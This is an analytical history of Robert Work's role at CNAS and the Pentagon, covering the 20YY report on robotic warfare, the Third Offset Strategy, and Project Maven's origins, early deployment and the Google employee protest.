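# Robert Work, the Center for a New American Security and the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy

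## Work's year leading CNAS and the 2014 report on robotic war

Robert O. Work (born 1953) is an American defence analyst and retired Marine colonel who served as Deputy Secretary of Defense, the second-highest post at the Pentagon, from May 2014 to July 2017. In office he championed the Third Offset Strategy, an effort to keep the US military ahead of Russia and China by putting artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy into its forces. He also signed the memo that created Project Maven, a programme to apply machine learning to drone video. He came to the job from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, and went back there afterwards. *20YY*, a CNAS report on robotic warfare that he wrote with Shawn Brimley, the centre's director of studies, presented much of the thinking behind the strategy in 2014, before he took office.

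Work spent 27 years in the Marine Corps. He commanded an artillery battery and then a battalion, and worked at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, according to the Department of Defense's *Robert O. Work* (2015). His last assignment was as senior aide to Richard Danzig, then Secretary of the Navy. In 2002 he joined the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington institute that studies long-range military planning, where he became vice president and directed war games for the Pentagon. He advised Barack Obama's transition team in 2008, served as Under Secretary of the Navy from 2009 to 2013, and became chief executive of CNAS on 22 April 2013.

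Danzig chaired the CNAS board that hired Work, according to the centre's announcement, *Center for a New American Security Names New Chief Executive Officer* (2013). Such overlaps are common at CNAS. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in 2007, and in 2009 Flournoy left to become the Pentagon's Under Secretary for Policy. The chief operating officer, Nate Tibbits, went to the presidential personnel office to work on national security appointments, according to a staff notice in Small Wars Journal. Flournoy left the Pentagon in 2012 and was on the CNAS board when it chose Work. Federal News Network's *After Navy role, Work to head CNAS think tank* (2013) described the centre as close to the Obama administration, which seems fair. Its donors have included Northrop Grumman, Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, as well as the US government, and critics on the left have attacked it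 for taking contractors' money. CNAS takes no institutional positions and holds its authors responsible for what they publish, so an idea credited to CNAS usually belongs to someone who was working there at the time.

### Guided munitions and battle networks

Until the 1940s, almost no bullet, shell or bomb could be steered after it was fired or dropped. Most missed, and they missed by more the further they flew. Half the bombs from an American B-17 in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from the aim point. Armies compensated by using more munitions. A guided munition corrects its path after launch, so its accuracy does not fall with range. The first successes came in 1943, when German and American torpedoes homed on sound and two radio-guided German bombs sank the Italian battleship *Roma*.

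Accuracy improved unevenly after that, but the improvement was obvious by the end of the Vietnam War. American aircraft dropped more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia between February 1972 and February 1973, and about 48 per cent were direct hits, according to Barry Watts's CSBA study *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (2007). When one or two rounds are enough to destroy a target, a small force with guided weapons may defeat a much larger one without them.

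To use a long-range weapon against a ship beyond the horizon, a crew has to know where the ship is. A battle network provides this information by connecting three "grids". The sensor grid finds and tracks targets. The command grid shares the resulting picture, selects which targets to attack and passes on the orders. The effects grid consists of the weapons and units that carry out the attack.

Work and Brimley illustrated the idea with British air defence in 1940. Radar stations and human spotters formed the sensor grid. Hardened operations centres, linked by radio and buried telephone cable, formed the command grid, and the effects came from fighter squadrons, radar-controlled anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons. The network deprived the German bombers of surprise and let an outnumbered air force gather its fighters where the raid was heading. It did not improve the pilots' aim. They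 still fired unguided machine-gun rounds into massed formations, and this began to change only when air defences acquired guided missiles.

### The first two offsets

An offset strategy uses better technology and new ways of fighting to cancel an opponent's military strengths instead of matching its numbers. In the 1950s the Soviet Union had far larger land forces in Europe than the United States and its allies could afford to match. President Eisenhower responded with the "New Look", which relied on nuclear weapons, including short-range ones for the battlefield. The threat worked while the United States held a clear nuclear lead. After the Soviet Union reached parity, using such weapons to stop a tank invasion would have risked nuclear retaliation, and the threat "simply wasn't credible anymore", Work told Small Wars Journal in January 2018.

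The second offset replaced nuclear explosive power with accuracy. In 1975 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter drafted the summary of a Pentagon research study of whether conventional weapons with "near zero miss" could do jobs that planners had reserved for nuclear ones. Three years later William Perry, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, set up the Assault Breaker programme to test this. Wide-area sensors would spot Soviet armoured units well behind the front. Missiles would then release submunitions, small weapons that home in on individual vehicles, over those units to stop the reinforcements before they reached the battle.

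By the early 1980s, demonstrations at White Sands in New Mexico had shown that the technique was feasible. It made the strongest impression in Moscow. Watts recounts that the Soviet General Staff was discussing the threat in its classified journal by the late 1970s, and in 1984 its chief, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, said that such systems could approach the effects of nuclear weapons. The US Air Force stayed sceptical of guided bombs until the Gulf War of 1991. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of American munitions in that war and nearly 65 per cent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

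In the same interview, Work said that the all-volunteer force and realistic training, supported by Perry's weapons, helped the United States regain its conventional lead. In an August 2014 speech covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he credited the strategy to Harold Brown, the Defense Secretary in the late 1970s.

In 2007 Watts thought that only China had the resources to compete with American guided weapons on equal terms, and only in the longer run. Seven years later Work and Brimley held that this second American advantage was already eroding, and at an accelerating rate. Chinese ballistic missiles could reach US forward bases throughout East Asia and aircraft carriers well out into the Western Pacific, while Iran was pursuing guided weapons and passing some to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Their evidence came more from inventories than from battles. In the fights they cited,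 such as Egypt's against Israel in 1973 and Hezbollah's in 2006, weaker forces had used guided weapons to even the odds in particular engagements, but nobody had yet fought the United States with a comparable guided-weapons network.

### The argument of *20YY*

*20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age* takes parity in guided weapons as its starting point. If an enemy can fire dense, accurate salvos, crewed ships and aircraft must become stealthier, shoot from further away or carry defences that can survive repeated attack. All three are expensive. The F-22 and F-35 fighters cost far more than the aircraft they replaced, and Work and Brimley saw no prospect of replacing existing crewed platforms one for one.

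Personnel were also becoming more expensive. Using figures from Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at CSBA, they calculated that pay and benefits per active-duty member rose 57 per cent between fiscal years 2001 and 2012, or 4.2 per cent a year after inflation. Personnel costs rose from 30 to 34 per cent of the Pentagon's base budget over the same period. They warned that the share could reach 46 per cent by 2021, even if growth per person slowed to its historical rate of 2.6 per cent.

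That last figure depends heavily on the assumption that budgets would stay flat or fall. Nine years of growth at 2.6 per cent, with the same number of troops, would raise the share from 34 to roughly 43 per cent of a budget that kept pace with inflation. To reach 46 per cent, the budget would also have to shrink by about 7 per cent in real terms. The projection therefore assumes that the budget falls while troop numbers stay the same, but Work and Brimley concluded that the armed forces would get smaller just as the battlefield became more lethal.

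Work and Brimley saw unmanned systems as a way out of this squeeze. The Pentagon already owned 10,964 unmanned aircraft, and at least 75 countries were investing in unmanned systems, according to a count they took from the writer P. W. Singer. But most American drones needed a remote pilot, supplemented crewed forces and had flown where enemies could not shoot them down. Work and Brimley expected the next generation to differ because of advances in computing, AI, robotics and miniaturisation. Government research had produced stealth, satellites and precision navigation during the Cold War, but companies with civilian customers were now paying for much of the development of these newer technologies, which would make capable machines cheaper for everyone, including rivals.

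Finally, Work and Brimley argued that cheap robots would bring back the advantage of numbers, which guided weapons had seemed to make obsolete. In missile defence, for example, a defender who fires two interceptors, each costing $10 million to $15 million, at every incoming missile will lose a long exchange, however well the interceptors work. Large numbers of expendable drones could put an enemy's air defences in the same position. A swarm could keep fighting after losing many drones, whereas the loss of one expensive aircraft removes everything that aircraft could do. Networked machines could also react and coordinate faster than human crews, with people still authorising lethal attacks. They thought the winners would be those who best combined human and machine judgement, as mixed teams had done in chess.

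This is the weakest part of the case. The drones have to be cheap, but giving them enough range and capability to be useful raises their price. Watts had already found this problem with missiles. A guidance-kit bomb that an aircraft must carry close to its target cost less than $33,000, while a Tomahawk cruise missile, which can fly a thousand miles with comparable accuracy, cost $1.98 million. Work and Brimley conceded that some advanced unmanned systems might cost as much as crewed ones, and looked to training and operations for the savings. They did not estimate the price of a swarm that could cover the distances of the Western Pacific. They also gave no date for the change, choosing "20YY" to avoid arguing over the decade, so their insistence that the transition was "no longer a matter of if" is very hard to prove wrong.

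They did not expect the change to be comfortable for the United States. In September 2013 a Chinese military drone had flown towards the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and Japan had scrambled fighters in response. Crews of ships and aircraft have decades of custom to draw on in such encounters. No comparable customs existed for unmanned systems, and Work and Brimley considered the risk of miscalculation in the seas around China "quite high". Parity in guided weapons made matters worse by rewarding whoever struck first. In a shorter version of the argument, Brimley and Scharre, in *Time to Get Ready for War in the Robotic Age*, were blunter: autonomous weapons "could spark an accidental war". (Paul Scharre led the wider CNAS project on robotic warfare.)

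The other danger was surprise, because a rival could build a robotic weapon from commercial technology and test it with less risk of detection than a crewed aircraft or ship. A Japanese team had recently dominated a rescue-robot contest sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Work and Brimley thought less friendly countries could do as well. Small, rich states might also field forces far out of proportion to their populations.

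The report contains very little about what the Pentagon should buy. It called for new operating concepts, more research spending and more experiments, and warned that the services would spend shrinking budgets on preserving old platforms. But it proposed no programme to start or cancel, and attached no sum to the research. Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia, made much the same complaint within days in *CNAS Report on War in the Robotic Age* (Waxman, 2014). He found the report provocative but wanted more on policy, and thought it passed too quickly over crisis stability. He acknowledged that more was to come, since CNAS (2014) had presented the report as the first product of a multiyear initiative. The vagueness makes the report's influence harder to trace, because a later programme might fit its outlook very well, but the report gave officials no list of projects to carry out.

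### Where the ideas came from

The older half of the argument, about guided weapons and battle networks, began outside CNAS. Work and Brimley acknowledged in their notes that much of it came out of a year of conversations between Work and Watts in 2006, when they were colleagues at CSBA. Watts had likewise credited those conversations with most of his own study's main conclusions. He wrote that Work had been "a step or two ahead" of him on the question of why some parts of the military took up guided weapons decades before others.

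He also credited Work with the more consequential idea that if cost stopped depending on range, as accuracy already had, an attacker could generally overwhelm any defence at a chosen point by firing a large enough salvo. This argument, made some seven years before *20YY*, is close to the case for swarms and suggests that Work brought the idea with him to CNAS.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment influenced both men. Its director, Andrew Marshall, had sponsored studies of future war for decades. In November 1993 Michael Vickers drafted a paper for the office that imagined a war between two large states with equal guided weapons. It led to a series of war games called Future Warfare 20XX, which ran from 1995 to December 2000 and pitted the United States against a large opponent of roughly equal capability. The players concluded, among other things, that attack would tend to beat defence.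 Work took part in these games and used that experience in his talks with Watts. The 2014 report's title also came from the games. The organisers had written "20XX" to avoid quarrels about the year, and Work and Brimley used the next letter, "20YY", for the regime they expected to follow.

Earlier writers had also discussed military robots. Work and Brimley quoted Wayne Hughes, a retired Navy captain who had written of an "age of robotics" in a book on naval tactics in 2000. Watts had discussed autonomous weapons in 2007 and had noticed the services' reluctance to adopt them. Air Force leaders, for example, insisted on adding a data link to one self-guiding weapon so that a person could intervene after its release. But Watts expected robots to alter warfare within the existing system of guided weapons, and thought that lasers, which strike at the speed of light, were more likely to overturn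 that system. Work and Brimley instead expected unmanned systems to bring the new era, and treated lasers as one of several supporting technologies, useful partly as a defence against swarms.

*20YY* added that reversal, the budget case and the emphasis on commercial technology. CNAS deserves some credit for these additions. Brimley had co-written a survey of disruptive military technologies there in September 2013, and Scharre contributed to *20YY* and then led the project that followed it. But Work had been at the centre for only nine months when *20YY* came out on 22 January 2014, and Obama nominated him as Deputy Secretary of Defense sixteen days later. The Senate confirmed him on 30 April, and CNAS announced on 1 May that Flournoy would replace him (Think Tank Watch, 2014).

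## The Third Offset Strategy at the Pentagon, 2014 to 2017

By the end of June 2014, two months after taking office, Work and two aides, Greg Grant and Ylli Bajraktari, had sketched five lines of effort: treat Russia and China as competitors, write new operating concepts, look for new technology, test ideas in war games, and decide which capabilities to show rivals and which to hide. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first was the hardest to get accepted, because the Obama White House still hoped for a friendlier relationship with Beijing and would not accept language describing China as a potential adversary. The history is the fullest account available, but it was written at the RAND Corporation for the Pentagon's own history office and relies heavily on interviews with Work and his colleagues.

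Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel made the effort public on 15 November 2014, when he announced a Defense Innovation Initiative in a speech in California. He expected it to grow into a third offset strategy and put Work in charge of it. He named robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and 3D printing, and conceded that the Pentagon did not dominate these fields, according to The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014). Nine days later Obama announced Hagel's resignation. *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (CNAS, 2014), an article CNAS carried that month, called the initiative Work's "brainchild" and credited Hagel with giving him political cover. Ashton Carter, Work's predecessor as deputy, became Defense Secretary in February 2015 and kept the effort going.

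The Third Offset Strategy was very broad at first. Work discussed it at a CNAS forum in January 2015 with Jean-Paul Palomeros, the NATO general responsible for modernising the alliance's forces (Work and Palomeros, 2015, *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*). Work listed undersea drones, sea mines, high-speed missiles, new jet engines, rail guns and lasers, and said that "offset strategies", in the plural, might be more accurate. Flournoy, who was chairing, asked what problem they were trying to solve and warned that the term could come to "mean all things to all people". Work's answer did little to clarify this. He suggested that fighting in the Middle East without large American ground forces was an offset strategy too.

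### The problem and the five building blocks

Work gave a more precise answer in December 2015, when he returned to CNAS for another speech. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) said that American deterrence depends on moving large forces across an ocean. Against Russia or China, he said, those forces would first have to enter the region through missile salvos as dense, accurate and long-ranged as their own, and then face equally advanced conventional weapons, all while under intense cyber and electronic attack.

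His best evidence was about electronic attack. Ukrainian commanders had reported that artillery hit them within minutes after they used their radios. Russian forces brought down Ukrainian drones by jamming GPS and turned artillery shells into duds by jamming their fuses. As evidence of the missile threat, he cited Russian strikes in Syria and Chinese exercises. These showed that both countries had the weapons, but not how the weapons would perform against an enemy that could fire back with similar ones.

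Work proposed putting AI and autonomy into every part of the battle network, using five "building blocks". The first was learning machines, for jobs with too much data or too little time for people. The agency that analyses American satellite imagery had a programme called Coherence Out of Chaos, which sorted incoming data and pointed analysts to what deserved a closer look. Two DARPA projects, ARC and BLADE, were supposed to find countermeasures to unfamiliar electronic signals during a flight. Previously, the crew of a jamming aircraft reported a new signal after landing, specialists reproduced it on the ground, and a countermeasure followed later, if at all. Work also cited Israel's Iron Dome, which does not fire at rockets that are going to land on empty ground. That sounds more like calculating trajectories than learning, so the category was loose.

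Work used the term "human-machine collaboration" for machines that help people make decisions. He liked to use the F-35 fighter as his example. Its computers combine data from all around the aircraft and display the result on the pilot's helmet, so the pilot spends less effort piecing it together and can decide faster.

Assisted human operations help a person carry out a task. Work compared them to a car's lane-departure warning. Soldiers would get wearable electronics, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons, and cockpit automation would let aircraft fly with smaller crews. He distinguished this from "enhanced" operations, which alter the person. A year later, in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), he gave the example of genetically modifying soldiers to go 48 hours without sleep. He said that America's rivals were pursuing enhancement,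 but offered no evidence in either talk.

Human-machine combat teaming meant people fighting alongside unmanned systems. The Army had paired its Apache helicopter with the Gray Eagle drone, and the Navy its P-8 patrol aircraft with the Triton drone. Work wanted to go much further. He wanted large underwater drones to release smaller ones, and a single commander to direct a whole swarm. At the time, each drone needed several operators.

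The last block was networked, semi-autonomous weapons that keep working under cyber and electronic attack. For example, the Pentagon was modifying the Small Diameter Bomb to fly without GPS. Later in the speech Work shortened the label to "autonomous weapons", which means something different, because a bomb that navigates without GPS can still be heading for a target that a person chose.

He then described how the blocks would work together. An American force fires seven missiles at a group of enemy ships. One flies high and observes how the ships defend themselves. If it detects something that is not in its library, it reports this over the network to a learning machine, which suggests a response. The mission commander approves a change, the network updates the software of the next seven missiles, and the second salvo is more effective than the first. Work later recalled in the essay *Algorithmic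 Warfare And Human-Machine Collaborative Battle Networks* that the strategy's framers thought the results could be "revolutionary" if an American network could operate at a higher tempo than any enemy's.

The scheme depended on the network surviving, and Work had just described opponents who were very good at attacking networks. He acknowledged "a lot of skepticism" inside the Pentagon about whether it could survive. He replied that careful design and defences that learn made a secure network possible, and that the military needed one anyway, though that need was no evidence that the effort would succeed.

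### What the Pentagon paid for

The budget request for fiscal year 2017 included $3.6 billion for the Third Offset, and $18 billion over five years, including $3 billion for human-machine teaming. Sadler (2016) noted in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* that the $3.6 billion was less than 1 per cent of a $582.7 billion defence budget. Inside Defense reported that more than $6 billion of the work was classified, so outsiders could not examine a large part of it.

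Work gave a different total in January 2017. He told Eliason (2017), in *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, that the Pentagon had "probably" put in about $25 billion over fiscal years 2016 to 2018. He compared this with a five-year defence programme of $3 trillion, of which it is less than 1 per cent. Because he used a five-year figure, he may have been adding up multi-year plans from successive budgets.

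The sums were deliberately small. Work told Breaking Defense (2016) that the Pentagon needed another year of thinking before it made "any firm bets", and that he was preparing as many demonstrations as possible for the next administration to choose from. Work, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a senior intelligence official co-chaired a panel of senior officials that met at least quarterly to oversee the demonstrations. The panel also supervised a revival of war games, and by early 2017 a new classified archive held results from more than 250 games.

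Some of the most tangible results had little to do with AI. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons, turned the SM-6 air-defence missile into an anti-ship weapon. Engineers also found that ordinary guns could fire a projectile they had developed for electromagnetic rail guns. This offered a cheaper way to shoot down missiles, which addressed the problem of costly interceptors raised in *20YY*.

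### The argument from chess

Work's case for keeping people in the system rested heavily on a 2005 chess tournament, which he thought mattered more than the 1997 defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by IBM's computer Deep Blue. In a speech covered by Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*, he said two amateurs using three personal computers had won the $20,000 tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. Chess players call such a team a "centaur". Work concluded that a person's strategic judgement and a computer's tactical precision together beat either alone, and that the same would hold in war. Scharre (2015) went further in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*. "Human-machine hybrid teams are the best in chess", he wrote, adding that they would be the best in combat too.

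The chess comparison no longer holds up well. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero program taught itself chess from the rules alone and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. Today's programs play far above any human champion, and a grandmaster who overrules one is much more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In 2005 computers were already very strong but still made mistakes that people could spot, so that year's result may reflect the period more than how people and machines work together in general.

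Research outside chess also gives the general claim little support. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two working alone. It tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, which is awkward for Work because he defined human-machine collaboration as helping people decide.

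His better argument, which doesn't depend on chess, was that automated systems use algorithms based on old data, while the military faces "a thinking adversary" who keeps changing strategy. The rules of chess never change, and both players can see the whole board. In war an enemy can hide, lie, feed false data to a sensor or use a weapon that nobody has seen before. A person may then notice that the machine's picture no longer matches reality. The case for teaming is therefore strongest in situations the machine can't handle, provided the person can recognize them.

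At Brookings, the journalist Sydney Freedberg raised this difficulty, citing drivers who follow their satellite navigation into lakes. Work replied that the services should choose commanders who consider the machine's advice and then use their own experience, and that he had asked for a study of how enemies might corrupt learning machines. Such commanders help only if they overrule the machine at the right moments, and Work gave no evidence that they would.

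Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science, had made a related criticism in War on the Rocks' *Man, the Machine, and War*. He thought full automation was out of the question, but warned that good collaboration with machines was hard to achieve, especially with adaptive ones. He also noted that the idea was old. The computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider had proposed a "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, with battle planning as one of its uses. By January 2017 Work was more careful, telling Eliason that whether to pair a person with software or a whole unit with machines was "still debatable", though he saw growing evidence for both.

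### How much came from CNAS

In March 2018 CNAS published *Building the Future Force* by Brimley, Hendrix and colleagues (2018). In the foreword Flournoy wrote that *20YY* had become "the intellectual foundation" of the Third Offset Strategy. She was not a neutral judge, having succeeded Work as head of CNAS, and she was writing a tribute to Brimley, who had died that January. But the two sets of ideas do have a lot in common:

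| Point | *20YY*, January 2014 | Third Offset, as Work presented it from 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Rivals reach parity in guided weapons | The same, with more stress on cyber and electronic attack |
| Main technology | Unmanned systems, supported by AI | AI and autonomy throughout the battle network |
| Role of people | Combine human and machine judgement, as in chess | The same, with the same example |
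| Source of technology | Increasingly commercial, so open to rivals | The same, with new offices to deal with companies |
| Main reason to act | Crewed forces are becoming too expensive and too few | Deterring Russia and China |
| What to buy | No programmes named | Demonstrations, with larger choices left for later |

*20YY* and the Third Offset Strategy are most alike in the threat they describe and the role they give to people. Gentile and colleagues thought that the closing pages of *20YY* could serve "in many ways" as a summary of the strategy, and that Work returned to the Pentagon with a fairly clear idea of what he wanted.

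Work credits the name and the historical story behind the strategy to Paul Kaminski, who had led the development of stealth aircraft in the 1970s. In a lecture posted online on 22 January 2014, the day *20YY* came out, Kaminski described how the United States had twice used technology to offset Soviet strength. Watching the lecture and speaking to Kaminski gave Work the "hook" he needed.

The Pentagon's own studies also mattered. In 2014 the department revived the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, named after the 1970s study behind the second offset. Work has repeatedly said that "Third Offset" was shorthand for this programme. Much of it is classified, so its contribution is very hard to compare with that of a public report.

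The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on science and technology, supplied the emphasis on AI. Work said at Brookings that he had asked the board how to improve American battle networks, and it had told him that AI and autonomy were the one competition the country must dominate. Gentile and colleagues say that the board's study on autonomy "indelibly shaped" his thinking, and place this in their account of 2014. But the board carried out the study in 2015 and published it in June 2016, too late to have shaped Hagel's announcement. The timing does fit the change between Work's two CNAS speeches, from a long list of hardware in January 2015 to AI and autonomy in December. The board made AI and autonomy the top priority and gave them official backing, but it probably did not introduce Work to the idea, since *20YY* had already discussed both.

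In the December speech Work listed what the Pentagon had drawn on: the planning programme, the board, DARPA's projects, studies of threats to satellites and to American power projection, and an internal review of weapons programmes. He did not include *20YY*, though he was speaking at CNAS. He found "remarkable consistency" among these sources, which gave him confidence. The consistency justifies slightly less confidence than he took from it, because he had helped to start several of the studies and the people involved shared many assumptions.

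CSBA, Work's former employer, was studying the same problem. Its *Toward a New Offset Strategy* (2014), by Robert Martinage, proposed a surveillance and strike network that relied on unmanned systems, stealthy aircraft and undersea forces. Martinage had co-written the lessons-learned report on the 20XX war games in which Work took part, so the similarities may come from a shared background and do not show that either man took the idea from the other.

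The main text of *Building the Future Force* is more modest than its foreword. It traces Work's approach to two insights, Vickers's on parity in guided weapons and Work and Brimley's on robotic warfare. This seems about right. *20YY* was an important statement of what Work already thought, but "foundation" gives CNAS too much credit for ideas he had been developing since his time at CSBA, and too little to the Pentagon studies that turned them into a programme.

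### Rivals and the missing destination

The most serious objection to the strategy was that everyone could buy the technology, and Work agreed that they could. He said the Pentagon had known in the 1970s that the Soviet Union could not keep up in electronics, but could no longer make that assumption. He expected "fast followers" and was content with that as long as the United States stayed a fast leader. But an offset that rivals can soon copy is weaker than the first two. In the same speech, Work warned against counting on a lasting advantage but also asked Congress to help maintain one.

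Work's main reply was that people and organisation would decide who used the technology best. He often pointed to the years between the world wars, when all the major powers had access to tanks, aircraft and radios. France had more and better-armoured tanks than Germany in 1940, but had not built its forces for rapid manoeuvre. Work believed that people who grew up in a democracy would use the new tools with more initiative, and that authoritarian governments would drift towards full automation because they distrusted their own soldiers.

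Work called the last part a hypothesis, and his own example counts against it, because the army that gave its commanders more initiative in 1940 belonged to a dictatorship. When Freedberg asked whether the American advantage in people would last, Work was unwilling to say it would. Scharre agreed that people were the country's main advantage, but told Breaking Defense that the country's institutions were its main disadvantage, because a slow bureaucracy turned good ideas into "bloated Death Stars". In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) doubted that the United States would have a lasting advantage in AI and autonomy.

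Another objection was that nobody had defined the end state, and Work agreed. "We don't know the destination", he said at Brookings in December 2016. He argued that the earlier strategies had been aimed at one opponent with known weaknesses, whereas this one was aimed at two with different strengths. The Pentagon would use demonstrations to find out what worked before committing large sums. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but the budget contained no money to continue the projects after the demonstrations, so they would end unless a new administration chose to fund them.

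### After 2017

The Trump administration dropped the name but kept much of the content. Jim Mattis, its first Defense Secretary, thought the Third Offset was a way of getting capabilities on which to build a strategy, rather than a strategy itself. Work's successor, Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive, chaired the oversight panel only once, and it last met in the summer of 2018. Work later told Gentile and colleagues that he might have met less resistance if he had stuck with the name "Defense Innovation Initiative".

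Carter created most of the offices that lasted. He set up the Strategic Capabilities Office in 2012, before Work's return, and made it permanent in 2016. His Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the military with technology companies, also lasted.

The ideas reappeared in the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which made competition between states, rather than terrorism, the main concern of American defence and listed AI and autonomy among the key technologies. Work regards the strategy as essentially the Third Offset. Elbridge Colby, a former CNAS fellow who was the Pentagon official responsible for strategy, said that the 2018 document was broader and less focused on technology, but could not have existed without the earlier effort. Both men had an interest in seeing continuity, and Russia's seizure of Crimea and China's military growth would have pushed any administration in the same direction.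 Gentile and colleagues judged that the Third Offset had succeeded in changing how the Pentagon thought about rivals and dealt with industry. They wrote that it was too early to say whether it had offset any Russian or Chinese capability.

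## Project Maven, from the 2017 memo to today

Work created Project Maven on 26 April 2017, less than three months before he left office, to help analysts get through drone video. The project continued long after the name "Third Offset" fell out of use. By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using its main product, a platform that helps the US military find targets and plan strikes. The software company Palantir, Work's successors and a few determined officers built most of that.

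The idea came from Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer who arrived at the Pentagon in 2016 and joined the group working on the Third Offset. Work liked it and asked for a demonstration, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven. One of Cukor's colleagues went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, which was enough to impress Work.

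*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), credits Cukor with persuading Work to focus his strategy on AI. The dates don't fit, because Work had already put AI at the centre of the strategy in December 2015. Cukor more likely gave him a first project to try it on.

### The memo of 26 April 2017

Work's memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), is less than two pages long. He wanted the team to turn the Pentagon's "enormous volume of data" into useful intelligence quickly. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Work later gave the example of Gorgon Stare, an airborne camera system whose 21 full-time analysts got through about 15 per cent of its footage, according to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps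 Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018). At that rate, watching all of it would take 140 people. Allen (2017), an adjunct fellow at CNAS, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that most of the job was tedious, with analysts counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

The team's first task was to supply computer vision, software that recognises things in images, for video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against ISIS. The software had to detect objects, classify them and alert an analyst. Experts from industry and universities had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data and in which an occasional failure would not be disastrous.

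Work gave the team three duties. The first was to obtain algorithms and organise the labelling of data, since these models learn from images in which people have already marked the objects. The second was to find the computing power and a way of getting it to users. The third was to fit the results, in 90-day sprints, into "programs of record" (established programmes with their own budget lines). Analysts could then see the detections in software they already used.

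The Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence oversaw the team. Air Force general Jack Shanahan directed it, and Cukor ran it from day to day. Shanahan is not related to Work's successor, Patrick Shanahan. The armed services, the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's lawyers had seats on a steering group. But the team reported directly to Work every month, and he wanted the first report by 1 May, five days after he signed the memo.

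Maven's team labelled data, built computing clusters, trained models and collected users' complaints at the same time. Normally one Pentagon organisation writes the requirements for new equipment, another develops it, and others produce and field it. Each finishes before the next starts, so the process takes years. This works badly for AI, because developers learn what a model gets wrong only when people use it, and then have to retrain it. The Pentagon had given Maven special authority to buy quickly, which Cukor expected to allow about 36 months for experiments.

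Direct access to Work gave the team what Probasco calls "top cover" against the rest of the bureaucracy. Work also had reason to hurry. When Breaking Defense reported the memo, it noted that he was an Obama appointee staying on until the Senate confirmed his replacement, whom Trump had already named.

In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the team had managed its contracts successfully, so the shortcuts don't seem to have led to careless contracting. The inspector general mainly asked the team to write down its methods so that others could use them.

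### The first year

Maven began with six people, none of them an AI expert, and cost about $70 million. Cukor said Maven would look for 38 classes of object at first and that he hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

Labelling images was a large part of the effort. The Pentagon had years of old footage in storage, but the team couldn't use it with current systems. Volunteers from the armed services labelled new images inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on them, Manson told The Wire China. The team then turned to commercial firms, with mixed results. By December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images, and the team was aiming for a million by the end of January.

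The first algorithms reached analysts in early December, just over six months after the money arrived. Allen called this a "frankly incredible success" and reported strong praise from users. Manson, however, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Her account is the better guide to how the software performed, because she later interviewed hundreds of people about the project, while Allen was writing within weeks of the first deployment. But Allen was right that the project moved remarkably fast for the Pentagon.

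A contractor then worked with the operators in Somalia, and the models became somewhat useful for spotting people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. Such a tool can still help if analysts dismiss false alerts quickly and the rare true one matters a great deal, but it can also waste their time. The team struggled to tell whether it was helping or wasting time because they had no baseline for human accuracy on the same task.

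In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, including at least eight in Afghanistan.

### Google and the "moral hazard"

Google was one of the companies supplying the algorithms. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter saying that the company "should not be in the business of war". They wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The number of signatures later passed 4,000, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Defense Official ‘Alarmed’ About Google Retreat From AI Plan*.

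The employees' best argument was about control. Google's managers had assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied in their letter that once Google delivered the technology, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks, and that Google could not pass moral responsibility for it to customers. Their prediction has largely come true. Maven became a targeting system, and some of its founders told Manson they had always had that in mind, although for several years people avoided the word "targeting" even in internal discussions. Engineers deciding whether to help with "video analysis" therefore lacked important information.

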